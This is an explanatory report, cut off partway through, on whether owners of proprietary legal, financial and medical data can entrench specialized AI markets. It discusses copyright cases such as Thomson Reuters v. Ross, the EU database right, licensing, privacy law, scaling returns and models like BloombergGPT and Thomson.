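# Exclusive control of proprietary domain data and concentration in specialized AI markets

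## Domain data and the argument that it shuts out rivals

A domain corpus is a large collection of texts or records from one professional field, such as court decisions in law, patient records in medicine, share prices and company accounts in finance, or journal articles in science. A few companies own many of the best collections. Several of them now sell specialized AI (also called vertical AI), meaning models or products built for one field. Critics argue that such an owner can monopolize the AI market in its field by refusing to supply the data to anyone else. Defenders answer that the data matters less than critics think, and that owners would usually rather sell it than withhold it.

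The dispute has gone furthest in law. Thomson Reuters, a Canadian publisher and news company, owns the legal research service Westlaw, which contains more than 40,000 databases, according to Gillin's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026). Westlaw's main competitor, LexisNexis, belongs to the British group RELX, which also owns Elsevier, one of the largest publishers of scientific journals. Clio, which sells software for running law firms, bought a third big legal database, vLex/Fastcase, for $1 billion in a deal that closed in November 2025, according to LawNext's *Alexi Fires Back at Fastcase Lawsuit with Counterclaims Alleging Anticompetitive Conduct* (2026). In finance, the major data owners are Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group and S&P Global. Ownership is more scattered in medicine. Hospitals, insurers and sellers of record-keeping systems such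 as Epic hold the patient records, while publishers such as Elsevier and Wolters Kluwer own the reference works that doctors consult.

### Three layers of data

"The data" in these disputes can mean quite different things, and it helps to separate three layers.

Domain data consists of raw material, such as judgments or company filings, and an editorial layer that the owner adds, such as summaries, classifications and notes on whether a case is still good law. The best-known example of the editorial layer is Westlaw's headnotes, each of which summarizes one point of law from a judgment and links to the matching passage. An index called the Key Number System sorts judgments by the topics in their headnotes. The Third Circuit, a US appeals court, describes these features in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), its ruling on a start-up that used headnotes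 to train a rival search tool. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, claims copyright in the headnotes and disclaims it in the judgments.

The last layer consists of records of use: what people searched for, which results they opened, which answers they kept.

| Field | Raw material | Editorial layer | Records of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Judgments, statutes | Headnotes, topic indexes, notes on whether a case still stands | Lawyers' searches and the cases they open |
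| Medicine | Clinical notes, scans, test results | Diagnosis codes, specialists' labels on scans, digests of guidelines | What clinicians look up |
| Finance | Company filings, trades and prices | Accounts recast in a standard format, credit ratings | The securities that users follow |
| Science | Articles, experimental data | Subject indexing, links between citing and cited papers | Searches and downloads |

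Law and finance come closest to having free raw data, because courts publish judgments and securities regulators publish filings. Price data is a partial exception, since exchanges sell it. In medicine and science, newcomers may be unable to get even the raw data, because patient records are confidential and publishers hold the rights to many journal articles.

The editorial layer matters to an AI product because a document can be valid in itself and still be the wrong answer to a question, if a later ruling has superseded it and nothing in the text shows this. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Thomson*, which describes the language model of that name that Thomson Reuters released in August 2026. At Thomson Reuters, about 1,500 attorney-editors keep track of such changes as part of their work.

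The owners of professional databases may not, however, be ahead in records of use. Chen and colleagues expect that OpenAI and Anthropic hold records of users' general queries on a scale nobody else can match. Thomson Reuters does not train its model on customer data, although one of its scientists told Gillin that the next step includes turning "product activity" into training signals.

### Where the data enters an AI product

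Few makers of specialized AI train a model from scratch. Most start with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and train further. Thomson, for example, began as a version of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Developers can then add domain data at three points.

The earliest is continued pre-training. A language model first learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across a large body of text. Continued pre-training repeats this on new text from the field, so that the model absorbs the content into its parameters. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) describes an open Chinese legal model whose developers used 200 gigabytes of text for this, a fifth of it legal and the rest general. Such a mixture makes sense because a model that trains heavily on specialist text tends to lose other abilities, a problem known as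 catastrophic forgetting. According to Kardos-Nyheim (2026), in *How we built Thomson*, the ability to follow instructions is among the first to be lost. Thomson's developers selected 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a pool of more than 19 trillion, part public and part proprietary. They have so far used less than a tenth of what Thomson Reuters owns.

Later training shapes behavior more than knowledge. Developers may show the model good answers to imitate, or pairs of answers with the one an expert preferred marked. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. An editorial layer can supply ready-made examples. Each headnote pairs a statement of law with the passage that supports it, and Thomson Reuters used its headnotes to train an AI search function for Westlaw some years before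 it built Thomson. But much of the value at this stage comes from people rather than archives. Kardos-Nyheim describes senior lawyers working full-time for months on marking schemes for hard research questions, where a good answer needs fifteen parts and a plausible one has only nine.

Retrieval lets a model search a database and read the results while it answers, without changing its parameters. Elsevier's ClinicalKey, a reference service for hospitals, has a retrieval feature that answers clinical questions only from ClinicalKey's own books, journals and guidelines, according to *Elsevier makes new Ask AI Feature in ClinicalKey available* (2026). Larger systems retrieve in rounds. Chen and colleagues built one in which a planning model splits a question into a few topics and sends each to a separate researcher model with search tools. The planning model then reviews the findings, starts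 another round if there are gaps, and passes everything to a writer model that has no tools and must cite a document for each claim. Chen and colleagues stress that in professional work the authoritative evidence is often in licensed databases rather than on the open web.

A developer that has finished training keeps the trained model, lawsuits aside, even if its supplier stops providing data. But a developer that relies on retrieval needs access every day, and its product becomes outdated as soon as new judgments stop arriving. A refusal to license, in the sense used here, can therefore mean that the owner supplies nothing, sells subscriptions for people to read but prohibits training on the text, or supplies the data on condition that the buyer not make a competing product.

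### Upstream and downstream

Economists call the market for an input, such as data, the upstream market, and the market for the product made with it, such as specialized AI, the downstream market. A company that sells only data gains customers as the number of AI developers grows. If it also sells AI, each data license still brings in a fee but may also equip a competitor.

Most of the large owners of legal data are now in that position. Karpmyr's *Lexisnexis* (2026) reported that AI products made up 90 percent of LexisNexis's new sales by July 2026. In October the company put its legal content, court dockets, news and a law firm's own documents behind one prompt box in its assistant, Protégé, according to The Legal Wire's *What’s behind the Lexis+ with Protégé expansion* (2026). Clio's purchase made Fastcase a rival of Alexi, a Toronto start-up that sells AI-written legal memos and had licensed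 Fastcase's case law for nearly four years. Weeks after the deal closed, Fastcase sued Alexi for breach of that license, saying it wanted to protect its "competitive position", as quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Fastcase (Part of Clio) Sues Alexi* (2025).

Foreclosure means shutting rivals out of a downstream market, or raising their costs, by withholding an input. It can be partial. A rival that has to pay more, wait longer for updates or use less complete data may survive without posing a competitive threat.

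Data owners can also depend on AI laboratories. CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters's AI assistant, uses the company's own model for some tasks and other companies' general-purpose models for the rest. The laboratories that supply those models could sell to lawyers directly, so Thomson Reuters buys from potential competitors.

### The entrenchment argument

Entrenchment means that a leading firm's position becomes hard to challenge for reasons other than the quality of its product. The argument that ownership of data leads to it has five premises:

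1. The data is exclusive. One company, or very few, controls it, and others cannot lawfully get it elsewhere.
2. It makes a specialized AI product materially better, by enough that customers notice and choose accordingly.
3. Rivals have no adequate substitute, whether public sources, a corpus of their own or a cleverer model.
4. The owner gains by refusing. What it earns from weaker competition downstream exceeds the license fees it gives up.
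5. So the downstream market stays concentrated in the hands of the owners.

The last of these is strictly the conclusion, but it is also an empirical claim that one can check by counting competitors and watching prices.

Owners of domain data sometimes come close to asserting the argument's early premises. Steve Hasker, chief executive of Thomson Reuters, called building AI on its proprietary content and editorial expertise "an advantage only Thomson Reuters has". Clio's chief financial officer said that "there's really three datasets like this on the planet" and expected competitors to find it harder to keep up. Alexi (2026) made the full argument in its counterclaims against Clio. It alleged that only three comprehensive databases of case law exist, that a legal AI tool cannot do reliable work without one, that rebuilding one would take years or decades, and that Clio was cutting off supply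 to remove a competitor, which would leave lawyers with fewer choices and higher prices. Fastcase denies these allegations and says that the license always prohibited competitive use. Free Law Project (2025), a nonprofit with less at stake in that dispute, raised a similar concern when it joined legal start-ups in supporting Ross in the headnotes case, arguing that limits on the use of legal information threaten innovation.

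The argument's weakest point is that all its premises must hold for the same data. It isn't enough to show that one layer of data is essential and another is exclusive. Court judgments may well be indispensable to a legal research tool, but courts publish them. A rival might manage without headnotes, which are exclusive.

Many who accept the argument also claim that the law should make the owner share the data. Lawyers call an input an essential facility if rivals cannot compete without it and cannot reasonably duplicate it, and its owner may in some circumstances have a duty to supply it. An access remedy is a court order, settlement or law that imposes such a duty, usually on set terms. The legal claim does not follow automatically from the economic one, because competition law in both the United States and the European Union lets a company choose its customers by default, even if its position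 is very strong, and treats a duty to deal as the exception.

### The opposing case

The most obvious objection is that general-purpose models are catching up. Chen and colleagues compared Thomson with other models on a range of legal tests, mostly without access to any database. Thomson averaged 78.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.8, a general model from Anthropic, averaged 78.3. The open-weight Qwen model that Thomson is based on scored 73.3, so the extra training did help, but a general developer reached the same level without Westlaw's archive. Competition among general developers is also increasing. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) counts eight developers offering the best available combinations of quality and price, up from two three years earlier.

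Kardos-Nyheim, who works for Thomson Reuters, agrees that general ability will become abundant but draws the opposite lesson, that if everyone has a capable model, the corpus and the people who can tell a right answer from a nearly right one will stay scarce. The two sides disagree about how much of professional work will still depend on that corpus and those people once the model is good enough.

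Rivals may also have substitutes for proprietary data. Ross had about ten million uncopyrighted judgments, and Thomson Reuters argued in court that Ross could have built its product from those alone, as Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* recounts. That argument was about copying, but it is hard to reconcile with any suggestion that competitors cannot do without the editorial layer. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* also allows that AI may make entry easier by replacing labor and reducing the size at which a firm becomes efficient. If a model can write a decent case summary, a newcomer needs fewer editors. The same paper lists access to data among the risks and finds that the effect on competition depends heavily on the sector.

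Owners also have good reasons to sell their data. Elsevier's research assistant LeapSpace draws on its own articles and on those of more than 1,000 licensing partners, including the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to *Elsevier expands LeapSpace with new agentic capabilities*. Thomson Reuters (2026) has connected CoCounsel to outside tools, including Anthropic's Claude. These examples are limited evidence that new rivals can get data, because the LeapSpace publishers licensed their content to another large owner rather than a start-up, and connecting to a finished product does not supply the data behind it. Thomson Reuters does not license its headnotes to anyone, according to LawFuel's *Thomson Reuters* (2026).

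Finally, forced sharing may weaken the incentive to build the data. Paying 1,500 attorney-editors makes less sense if a competitor can get the results at a price set by a judge. This objection is strongest against sharing the editorial layer, which needs new spending every year, and weakest against sharing usage records, which accumulate as a by-product of selling the service. Raw material falls in between, because courts write the judgments at public expense but someone still had to find and digitize decades of old and unpublished ones. Alexi's claim that repeating this work would take a rival years or decades supports the third premise, but it is also a fair indication of how much the owners had to invest.

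## What makes a body of data exclusive

The first premise of the entrenchment argument is that the data is exclusive. Exclusive control comes from several sources, most of which cover only part of a corpus. Copyright applies to everyone but does not protect facts. A contract can restrict the use of facts too, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. Privacy law keeps most outsiders away from patient records, though it doesn't make anyone their owner. The table compares the sources of exclusivity across the three layers of data.

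| Source | Raw material | Editorial layer | Records of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Covers journal articles, but not judgments or facts | Covers original wording and selection | Covers very little |
| EU database right | Covers collections that cost a lot to gather | Covers costly checking and presentation | Doubtful, because the owner generates the records itself |
| Contract | Binds subscribers and licensees | Binds subscribers and licensees | May limit what the owner does with customers' searches |
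| Trade secrecy | Covers unpublished material | Covers internal guidelines and marking schemes | Strong |
| Privacy law | Strong for patient records | Weak | Applies where a search identifies a person |
| Access controls | Only as good as the scarcity of other copies | Strong behind a paywall | Strong, since outsiders never see the logs |
| Cost of collecting | High for old or scattered documents | High, and it recurs every year | A newcomer needs customers first |

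### Copyright from phone books to case reports

Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying facts or ideas. The US Supreme Court applied this to databases in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). Feist wanted to combine the listings of eleven telephone companies into one regional directory. Only Rural refused it a license, and Feist copied Rural's listings anyway, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to detect copying. The Court ruled for Feist because names and telephone numbers are facts and putting them in alphabetical order takes no creativity. It also rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which some lower courts had protected a compiler's labor. Since then, compilers have been able to copyright only an original selection or arrangement, and competitors may still copy the facts it contains.

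The older theory had already helped West, the company behind Westlaw. In 1985 Mead Data Central, which then owned Lexis, announced that its online judgments would show where each page began in West's printed volumes. American lawyers cite cases by West's volume and page, so a database without those numbers was much less useful to them. In *West Publishing v. Mead Data Central* (1986) the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an injunction against the plan because the numbers would reproduce West's copyrighted arrangement of cases. Mead later licensed the page numbers from West.

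After *Feist* that reasoning was hard to defend, and in *Matthew Bender v. West* (1998) the Second Circuit declined to follow it. The court let two makers of legal CD-ROMs use West's page numbers, because a computer program had set the page breaks without any creative judgment. In a companion decision it also let one of them, HyperLaw, copy judgments from West's volumes as long as it left out the headnotes. HyperLaw could keep West's small additions, such as the lawyers' names and citations to other reports. The text of a judgment therefore remains free to copy even when the only convenient source is a private publisher's book.

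Copyright in the editorial layer has two other limits. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court denied copyright in annotations to Georgia's statutes. LexisNexis had drafted them for a state commission, which was legally their author and acted for the legislature. LexisNexis keeps its rights in the annotations it writes on its own account. US copyright has also expired on everything published before 1931, including West's early headnotes.

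### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

None of those cases decided whether a rival could train an AI system on headnotes. Ross Intelligence, founded by three computer science students from the University of Toronto, wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's plain-language question with passages from judgments. Ross had the judgments, according to the Third Circuit's opinion, but its system also had to learn what makes a passage a good answer. Ross asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused to supply a competitor, according to Stevens & Lee.

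Ross then got about 25,000 memos from LegalEase Solutions, a legal services company. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, which the drafters labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters used thousands of headnotes to make the questions easier to frame. The passages they labeled great were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote. So Ross's system learned from both the wording of Westlaw's editors and their decisions about which passage supports which point.

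Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and the case continued after Ross shut down in early 2021. In 2023 Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the Delaware trial court, largely refused to decide the case without a jury. He revised that ruling on February 11, 2025, and decided the main questions for Thomson Reuters. An expert for Ross had identified 2,830 headnotes that the memo questions closely resembled, although the judgments used quite different words. Bibas compared the texts one by one, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (2025), and found that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 headnotes. He left open whether the copyright in some of them had expired.

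#### Originality and merger

Ross argued that a short restatement of a judge's holding is not original enough for copyright. Bibas compared the editor to a sculptor. No artist owns a block of marble, but a sculptor makes a new work by choosing what to cut away. On this view, even a headnote that quotes the judge word for word is original, because an editor chose which sentence to quote. On appeal, according to Law360, Ross replied that a sentence nobody can own in a judgment cannot become property when someone copies it out.

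On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit affirmed. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the court, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and found that the headnotes had the necessary "creative spark." The opinion describes how editors pick the most important points in a judgment, include only the essential facts, aim for at most 800 characters, and make each headnote understandable to someone who has not read the case. The court did not decide whether the Key Number System is original, because Ross had never argued the point.

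Ross also raised a defense called merger. If there are only a few ways to express an idea, a copyright in any of them would amount to a copyright in the idea, so courts protect none of them. Bibas rejected the defense because a point of law can be put in many ways. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that supports authors who want their work to be widely read, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the appeals court got this wrong too.

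The opinion's description of the editing partly supports this criticism. Thomson Reuters tells its editors to generally follow the court's language and to put accuracy above everything else, which leaves little room for variety. But the infringement ruling covers only headnotes whose wording departs from the judge's, so there was already at least one other way to state each point. The merger objection is much stronger against verbatim headnotes. Bibas's analogy between an editor and a sculptor would give Thomson Reuters copyright in those as well, but the finding of copying does not extend to them.

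The same problem arises in finance, where courts have protected some prices but not others. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit protected a newsletter's wholesale prices for collectible coins because its editors used judgment to estimate them. In 2007 the Second Circuit refused copyright in a New York exchange's settlement prices for futures contracts under the merger doctrine. An owner of estimates or ratings probably has a better claim than an owner of recorded prices.

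#### Fair use

US law permits some copying without permission as fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the work. Judge Bibas found that purpose and market effect favored Thomson Reuters and that the other two factors favored Ross, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. The amount taken favored Ross partly because its customers never saw a headnote. Ross said it had used about 25,000 of 28 million headnotes.

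The Third Circuit viewed Ross's copying less favorably. Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026), which summarizes the opinion, lists "substantial copying" among the reasons against fair use, along with a highly commercial purpose and very little transformation. A use is transformative, roughly, if it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. That was hard for Ross to argue because it had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped customers would treat it as a substitute, and some law firms had switched.

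In April 2026 the same appeals court found that a website's copying of building codes was probably fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026). Ross's lawyer opened the June hearing by telling the judges that this decision required them to rule for Ross, the Third Circuit (2026) transcript shows. The analogy is flawed because people must obey a building code once a legislature adopts it, whereas a headnote has no legal force.

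The ruling is the first by a US appeals court on AI training and fair use, and how far it extends is disputed. The court stressed that Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing judgments. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nevertheless expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights-holders, considers the ruling a bad sign for the defendants in those cases, in Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026).

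Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, listed how Ross differed from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which also face copyright suits. Ross's AI was not generative, the legal summaries (headnotes) it copied were not very creative, and it competed more directly with the company it copied from. For specialized AI, the direct competition matters most. A start-up that trains on headnotes to sell legal research is in much the same position as Ross, even if its model writes its own answers. It can argue that writing answers is more transformative than finding passages, but it would still be competing for Westlaw's customers.

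#### A market in which the owner does not sell

Copying can harm a market by taking customers or by depriving the owner of license fees, and Judge Bibas found both. Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and its copying also affected a potential market for data to train legal AI. Thomson Reuters was not selling headnotes for that purpose, but Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that Bibas thought a potential market was enough and faulted Ross for failing to show that none could exist. He also dismissed the argument that the public benefits from wider access, writing that the public has "no right to Thomson Reuters's parsing of the law", a passage the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit discusses.

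The standard objection to counting unpaid license fees as market harm is that it is circular. Every copier could in theory have paid a fee, so if an unpaid fee proves harm, all unlicensed copying harms a market and the owner always wins on this factor. The objection seems even stronger when the owner has refused to sell a license. Thomson Reuters refused Ross's request for one, and the revenue it had turned down then counted as a loss. In June 2025, two California judges declined to count lost training fees in authors' lawsuits against Anthropic and Meta over books. One of them, Vince Chhabria, did so expressly to avoid this circularity.

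Defenders of the ruling have two replies. The first is that courts count only fees from markets that the Second Circuit described in 1994 as "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The AI Coalition for Data Integrity told the Third Circuit that a licensing market for AI training data is already established. The second is that copyright has always included the right to wait to sell, or never to sell. In 1987 the Second Circuit protected J.D. Salinger's opportunity to sell his letters even though he had said he did not intend to publish them.

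The second reply seems right under copyright law, but it also explains why *Ross* matters for the entrenchment argument. An owner that never licenses its editorial layer has much the same protection as one that licenses it to everybody, so refusing does little to weaken its position in a fair use case. Bibas could probably have reached the same result by considering only lost customers. However, the Third Circuit also counted harm to potential markets, according to Justia.

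Other data owners also had a stake in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's list of briefs in the case includes one from RELX, the parent of LexisNexis, supporting Thomson Reuters, its main competitor. The Association of American Publishers also supported Thomson Reuters, while libraries, technology trade groups and a group of newer legal research platforms backed Ross.

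The ruling may not be final. In November Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the three judges had asked the wrong question "at every turn" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on December 2, and Ross's lawyers plan to petition the Supreme Court (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*). They normally have 90 days to do so, and the Supreme Court takes only a small fraction of the cases brought to it.

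### The European database right

American law does not give people a property right in facts for the effort of collecting them. After *Feist*, Congress considered bills to change this but passed none. The European Union's 1996 Database Directive created such a right. Whoever makes a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of it. The right lasts 15 years, but a substantial new investment starts a new term, so a database that its owner keeps updating may never lose protection. The right applies to makers based in the EU, so an American publisher would need to hold its European databases through a European company.

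The EU's database right protects investment in collecting data rather than creating it. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the EU's Court of Justice held that the money a racing body spent on drawing up lists of runners did not count, because the body had created the lists itself. A search company's usage logs and an exchange's trade data seem to be created data too. A publisher that gathers judgments from hundreds of courts has a much better claim to the right.

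*CV-Online Latvia v. Melons* (2021) weakened the EU database right in a way that matters for AI. CV-Online ran a website of job advertisements. Melons ran a search engine that copied and indexed advertisements from several such sites, showed the job title, employer, place and date, and linked to the original. The Court of Justice held that this was extraction and reuse, but that CV-Online could prohibit it only if it threatened CV-Online's chance of recovering its investment. It told national courts to balance the database maker's interest in recovering its investment against users' and competitors' interest in getting the information and building new products with it.

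Melons sent job-seekers to the original page. A specialized AI product that copies a legal database and answers questions itself gives users less reason to visit the source, so it would probably fare worse under the same test. A tool that cites a document and links to the owner's copy is closer to Melons.

A 2019 European copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to copyrighted works or databases to copy them for computer analysis, known as text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that use. Research organizations and cultural institutions may do so for scientific research even if the owner objects. A commercial developer, however, needs permission if the owner has reserved the use, and an owner that sells its own AI is likely to do so.

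### Contracts and locked doors

An owner can restrict facts that copyright leaves free by making subscribers accept its terms before they see the data. ProCD spent more than $10 million compiling telephone listings from over 3,000 directories, then sold them on disc with a license that banned commercial use. After *Feist*, copyright law let anyone copy the listings, and one buyer, Matthew Zeidenberg, resold them online. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced the license against him. Licenses restrict specialized data in much the same way. Fastcase relies on its license terms, not on copyright in judgments, to argue that Alexi could not use its case law to compete.

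However, someone who gets the data without agreeing to the contract is not bound by its terms. Inducing another person to breach a contract can still be unlawful, and Thomson Reuters also made that claim against Ross over LegalEase's access to Westlaw.

Some American courts also refuse to enforce terms that merely duplicate copyright. Genius, a song lyrics website, sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms of service. The Second Circuit rejected the claim in 2022 because it was in substance a copyright claim and Genius did not own the lyrics. Courts have not settled how this ruling fits with *ProCD*, so it is unclear whether a company with a collection of public-domain judgments can rely on contract terms to stop others from copying it.

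The EU's Database Directive gives lawful users some freedoms that no contract can remove, but in *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015) the Court of Justice held that these apply only to databases protected by copyright or the database right. The owner of a database with neither protection is therefore freer to restrict its use by contract.

Passwords, download limits and blocks on automated access make the terms easier to enforce. They also matter legally, because US law treats breaking through a login more severely than reading an open page. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, a data analytics company, had probably not violated the federal computer-crime statute by scraping public LinkedIn profiles, but later that year the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

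### Secrecy and privacy

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It suits records of use, which never leave the company, and the marking schemes that senior lawyers write for training a model. It does not stop a competitor from working out the same information independently. Publication ends the protection, so judgments and journal articles cannot be trade secrets. A large collection might still qualify even if anyone can look up the individual entries. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit held that this was possible for a database of life insurance quotes, after a competitor had used a bot to take millions of them from a public website.

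Privacy law works differently, because it restricts the holder too. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital may use records to treat patients and run its own services, but in general it can't sell identifiable records without the patients' authorization. A vendor such as Epic may use the records it handles only as the law and its contracts with hospitals allow. These restrictions end once the data no longer identifies anyone. One accepted way to de-identify data is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, most dates and record numbers. This is fairly easy in a table of test results but much harder in a doctor's free-text notes, where a single sentence may identify a patient.

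Privacy law helps incumbents, because they already have the records and a newcomer has to persuade them to share. But each hospital controls only its own patients' data, so privacy law alone leaves the data with thousands of small holders. For one or a few companies to become entrenched, something more has to concentrate the data, such as a vendor's contracts that let it pool many hospitals' records.

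### Public documents, expensive collection

Court judgments are the hardest kind of data to call exclusive, because nobody owns them and no law stops a rival from collecting every one that American courts have issued. Collecting them all is still difficult. Older judgments are in printed volumes that someone has to scan, correct and strip of any headnotes still in copyright. Many state trial courts never publish their decisions, so a collector has to ask clerks for copies. Federal courts provide their opinions for free but charge ten cents a page, up to three dollars a document, for most of the other filings that show what a case was about.

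Competitors can clearly obtain a large part of the set. Even Ross, a small start-up, had ten million judgments, and nonprofit collections have made much of the older material available. But a collection with 98 percent of the judgments may lack the ruling that overturned the case a lawyer is reading, and the missing 2 percent are likely to be the hardest to find. Cost is therefore a much greater barrier to completing the collection than to assembling most of it.

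A data set compiled from documents that anyone may collect can be exclusive for some companies and not for others. For a company with ten employees, the years spent scanning documents and requesting them from clerks may be as effective a barrier as a copyright. A large AI developer could pay for the work if it expected to earn the money back. Licensing a finished set from an existing owner is quicker, but the owner can use the contract to forbid competing uses of documents that it could never have stopped the licensee from collecting itself.

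## How much training on proprietary data improves a specialized model

The second premise of the entrenchment argument is that proprietary data makes a specialized AI product materially better. An owner can train a model on its data or let the model search the data while answering. The gain from training is harder to measure, mostly because owners seldom publish comparisons of the same model with and without that training.

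### What a fair comparison needs

For that comparison, the developer would train one copy of a model on the proprietary corpus and another on the best text a rival could lawfully get, give both the same later training, and test them on work from the field. The difference in their performance would measure the advantage the proprietary data gives over a competitor. If the second copy got no extra text, the difference would usually be larger, because it would include gains that public documents, or more training of any kind, could also have produced.

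Most published comparisons set a specialized model against general models that differ from it in size, age and training history, and any of these differences could explain a win or a loss. Even careful testers can lack the right baseline. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of legal question answering in Thai, compares a family of Thai models with a related model that shares their ancestor, because the testers could not run the model that the family was directly built from.

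Where *NitiBench+* compares a legal model with the general model it was trained from, the results are mixed. OpenThai 2.0 Legal scored below its general model and never used the search tool, whereas the general model averaged 2.9 searches. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal beat its general model with search but did slightly worse without it. Legal training can evidently make a model worse, so a developer's decision to train on a corpus is not in itself evidence that the corpus helped.

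How much a model appears to improve also depends on the measure. Many developers report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text (lower is better). *Mecellem Models* (2026) found that the perplexity of a small Qwen model on Turkish legal text fell with every phase of continued pre-training. This is good evidence that the model learned the language of Turkish law, but much weaker evidence that it would give lawyers better answers.

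### Diminishing returns

Each additional document usually helps less than the one before. Researchers often describe this with a power law:

E(n) = E₀ + a·n⁻ᵝ

Here E(n) is the error rate after training on n units of data, and E₀ is the error that would remain even with unlimited data of this kind. The constant a sets how much error the data can remove, and β sets how fast. Because n enters as a power, each tenfold increase in data removes the same fraction of the remaining removable error, not the same number of percentage points.

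Suppose, using invented numbers, that n counts billions of words, E₀ is 10 percent, a is 20 points and β is 0.3. A model trained on one billion words then has an error rate of 30 percent. The rate falls to 20 percent at ten billion words, 15 percent at a hundred billion and 12.5 percent at a trillion. Each tenfold increase in data roughly halves the part of the error rate above E₀, since 10 to the power of −0.3 is about a half.

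If one company has a private archive of 100 billion words and everybody can use the public text, the company's lead depends almost entirely on how much public text there is.

| Public text (billion words) | Rival's error, public text only | Owner's error, public text plus archive | Owner's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 15.0% | 15.0 points |
| 10 | 20.0% | 14.9% | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 15.0% | 14.1% | 0.9 points |

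The example assumes that a model learns as much from a private word as from a public one, and learns the same things. If the archive covers something that public sources leave out, the rival model's error will level off at a higher value, however much public text the rival trains on. For the second premise, the most important fact about a field is probably whether it resembles the bottom row of the table or has a gap of this kind.

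Training curves flatten in practice. Chen and colleagues fitted a power law to the decline in error as Thomson, Thomson Reuters's language model, trained on its legal text. If their filters picked the best text from the pool of more than 19 trillion tokens, the next batch would help less than the one they used, although they expect more data to improve the model further.

*Biotech's AI Revolution Will Be Won in the Lab* (2026) discusses a *Nature Methods* paper in which Alan DenAdel and colleagues trained models of single cells on samples of different sizes from a corpus of 22.2 million cells. Performance tended to level off at a fraction of the full corpus. Law and finance have no published equivalent of this experiment, although the owners of the data could easily run one.

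### BloombergGPT

An early test in finance was BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that Bloomberg trained from scratch and announced in March 2023. Training on 708 billion tokens took 0.65 million GPU hours and cost about $2.67 million, according to *FinGPT* (2023), which describes an open alternative. About half of the text was general. The financial half consisted of web pages, news, company filings, press releases and Bloomberg's own material, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025).

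Most of the financial text used to train BloombergGPT was web pages that Bloomberg had gathered. Text written by Bloomberg's staff made up less than 1 percent of the training data, according to the company's paper, *BloombergGPT* (2023). The project therefore mainly tested whether a lot of financial text, much of it public, improves a model. At the time it seemed to, because BloombergGPT beat other models by a wide margin on tasks such as judging the sentiment of financial news and answering questions about company reports. But those were general models of different sizes, so the comparison could not show how much of the margin came from the financial text.

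GPT-4 came out in the same month. Researchers at Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan soon ran it on published financial tests for which Bloomberg had reported scores. Although OpenAI had no access to Bloomberg's archive, GPT-4 scored higher than BloombergGPT on most of the tests, including sentiment and questions that need arithmetic on company accounts. BloombergGPT did better at identifying the names of people and companies.

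Bloomberg's data may still have been valuable. GPT-4 was a far more expensive model, and it might have done even better with Bloomberg's archive. Outsiders also could not run Bloomberg's 12 internal tests, where its own data was most likely to help. But the comparison does show that one step in general ability helped more than a very large amount of financial text. *FinGPT* adds that financial models become outdated quickly because markets change, and that a company that trains from scratch pays the full cost again each time it updates its model.

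### Thomson

Thomson Reuters avoided that cost by improving an existing model. Chen and colleagues began with Qwen3.5-397B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason and follow instructions, and changed it in five steps:

1. They edited its weights and showed it pairs of better and worse answers, so that its replies on contested political topics would match a publicly written constitution. Its average on legal tests slipped from 73.3 percent to 72.7.
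2. They continued its pre-training on 200 billion tokens. Proprietary documents made up about a third. Another third was machine-written rephrasings of those documents in other formats, and the rest was general text.
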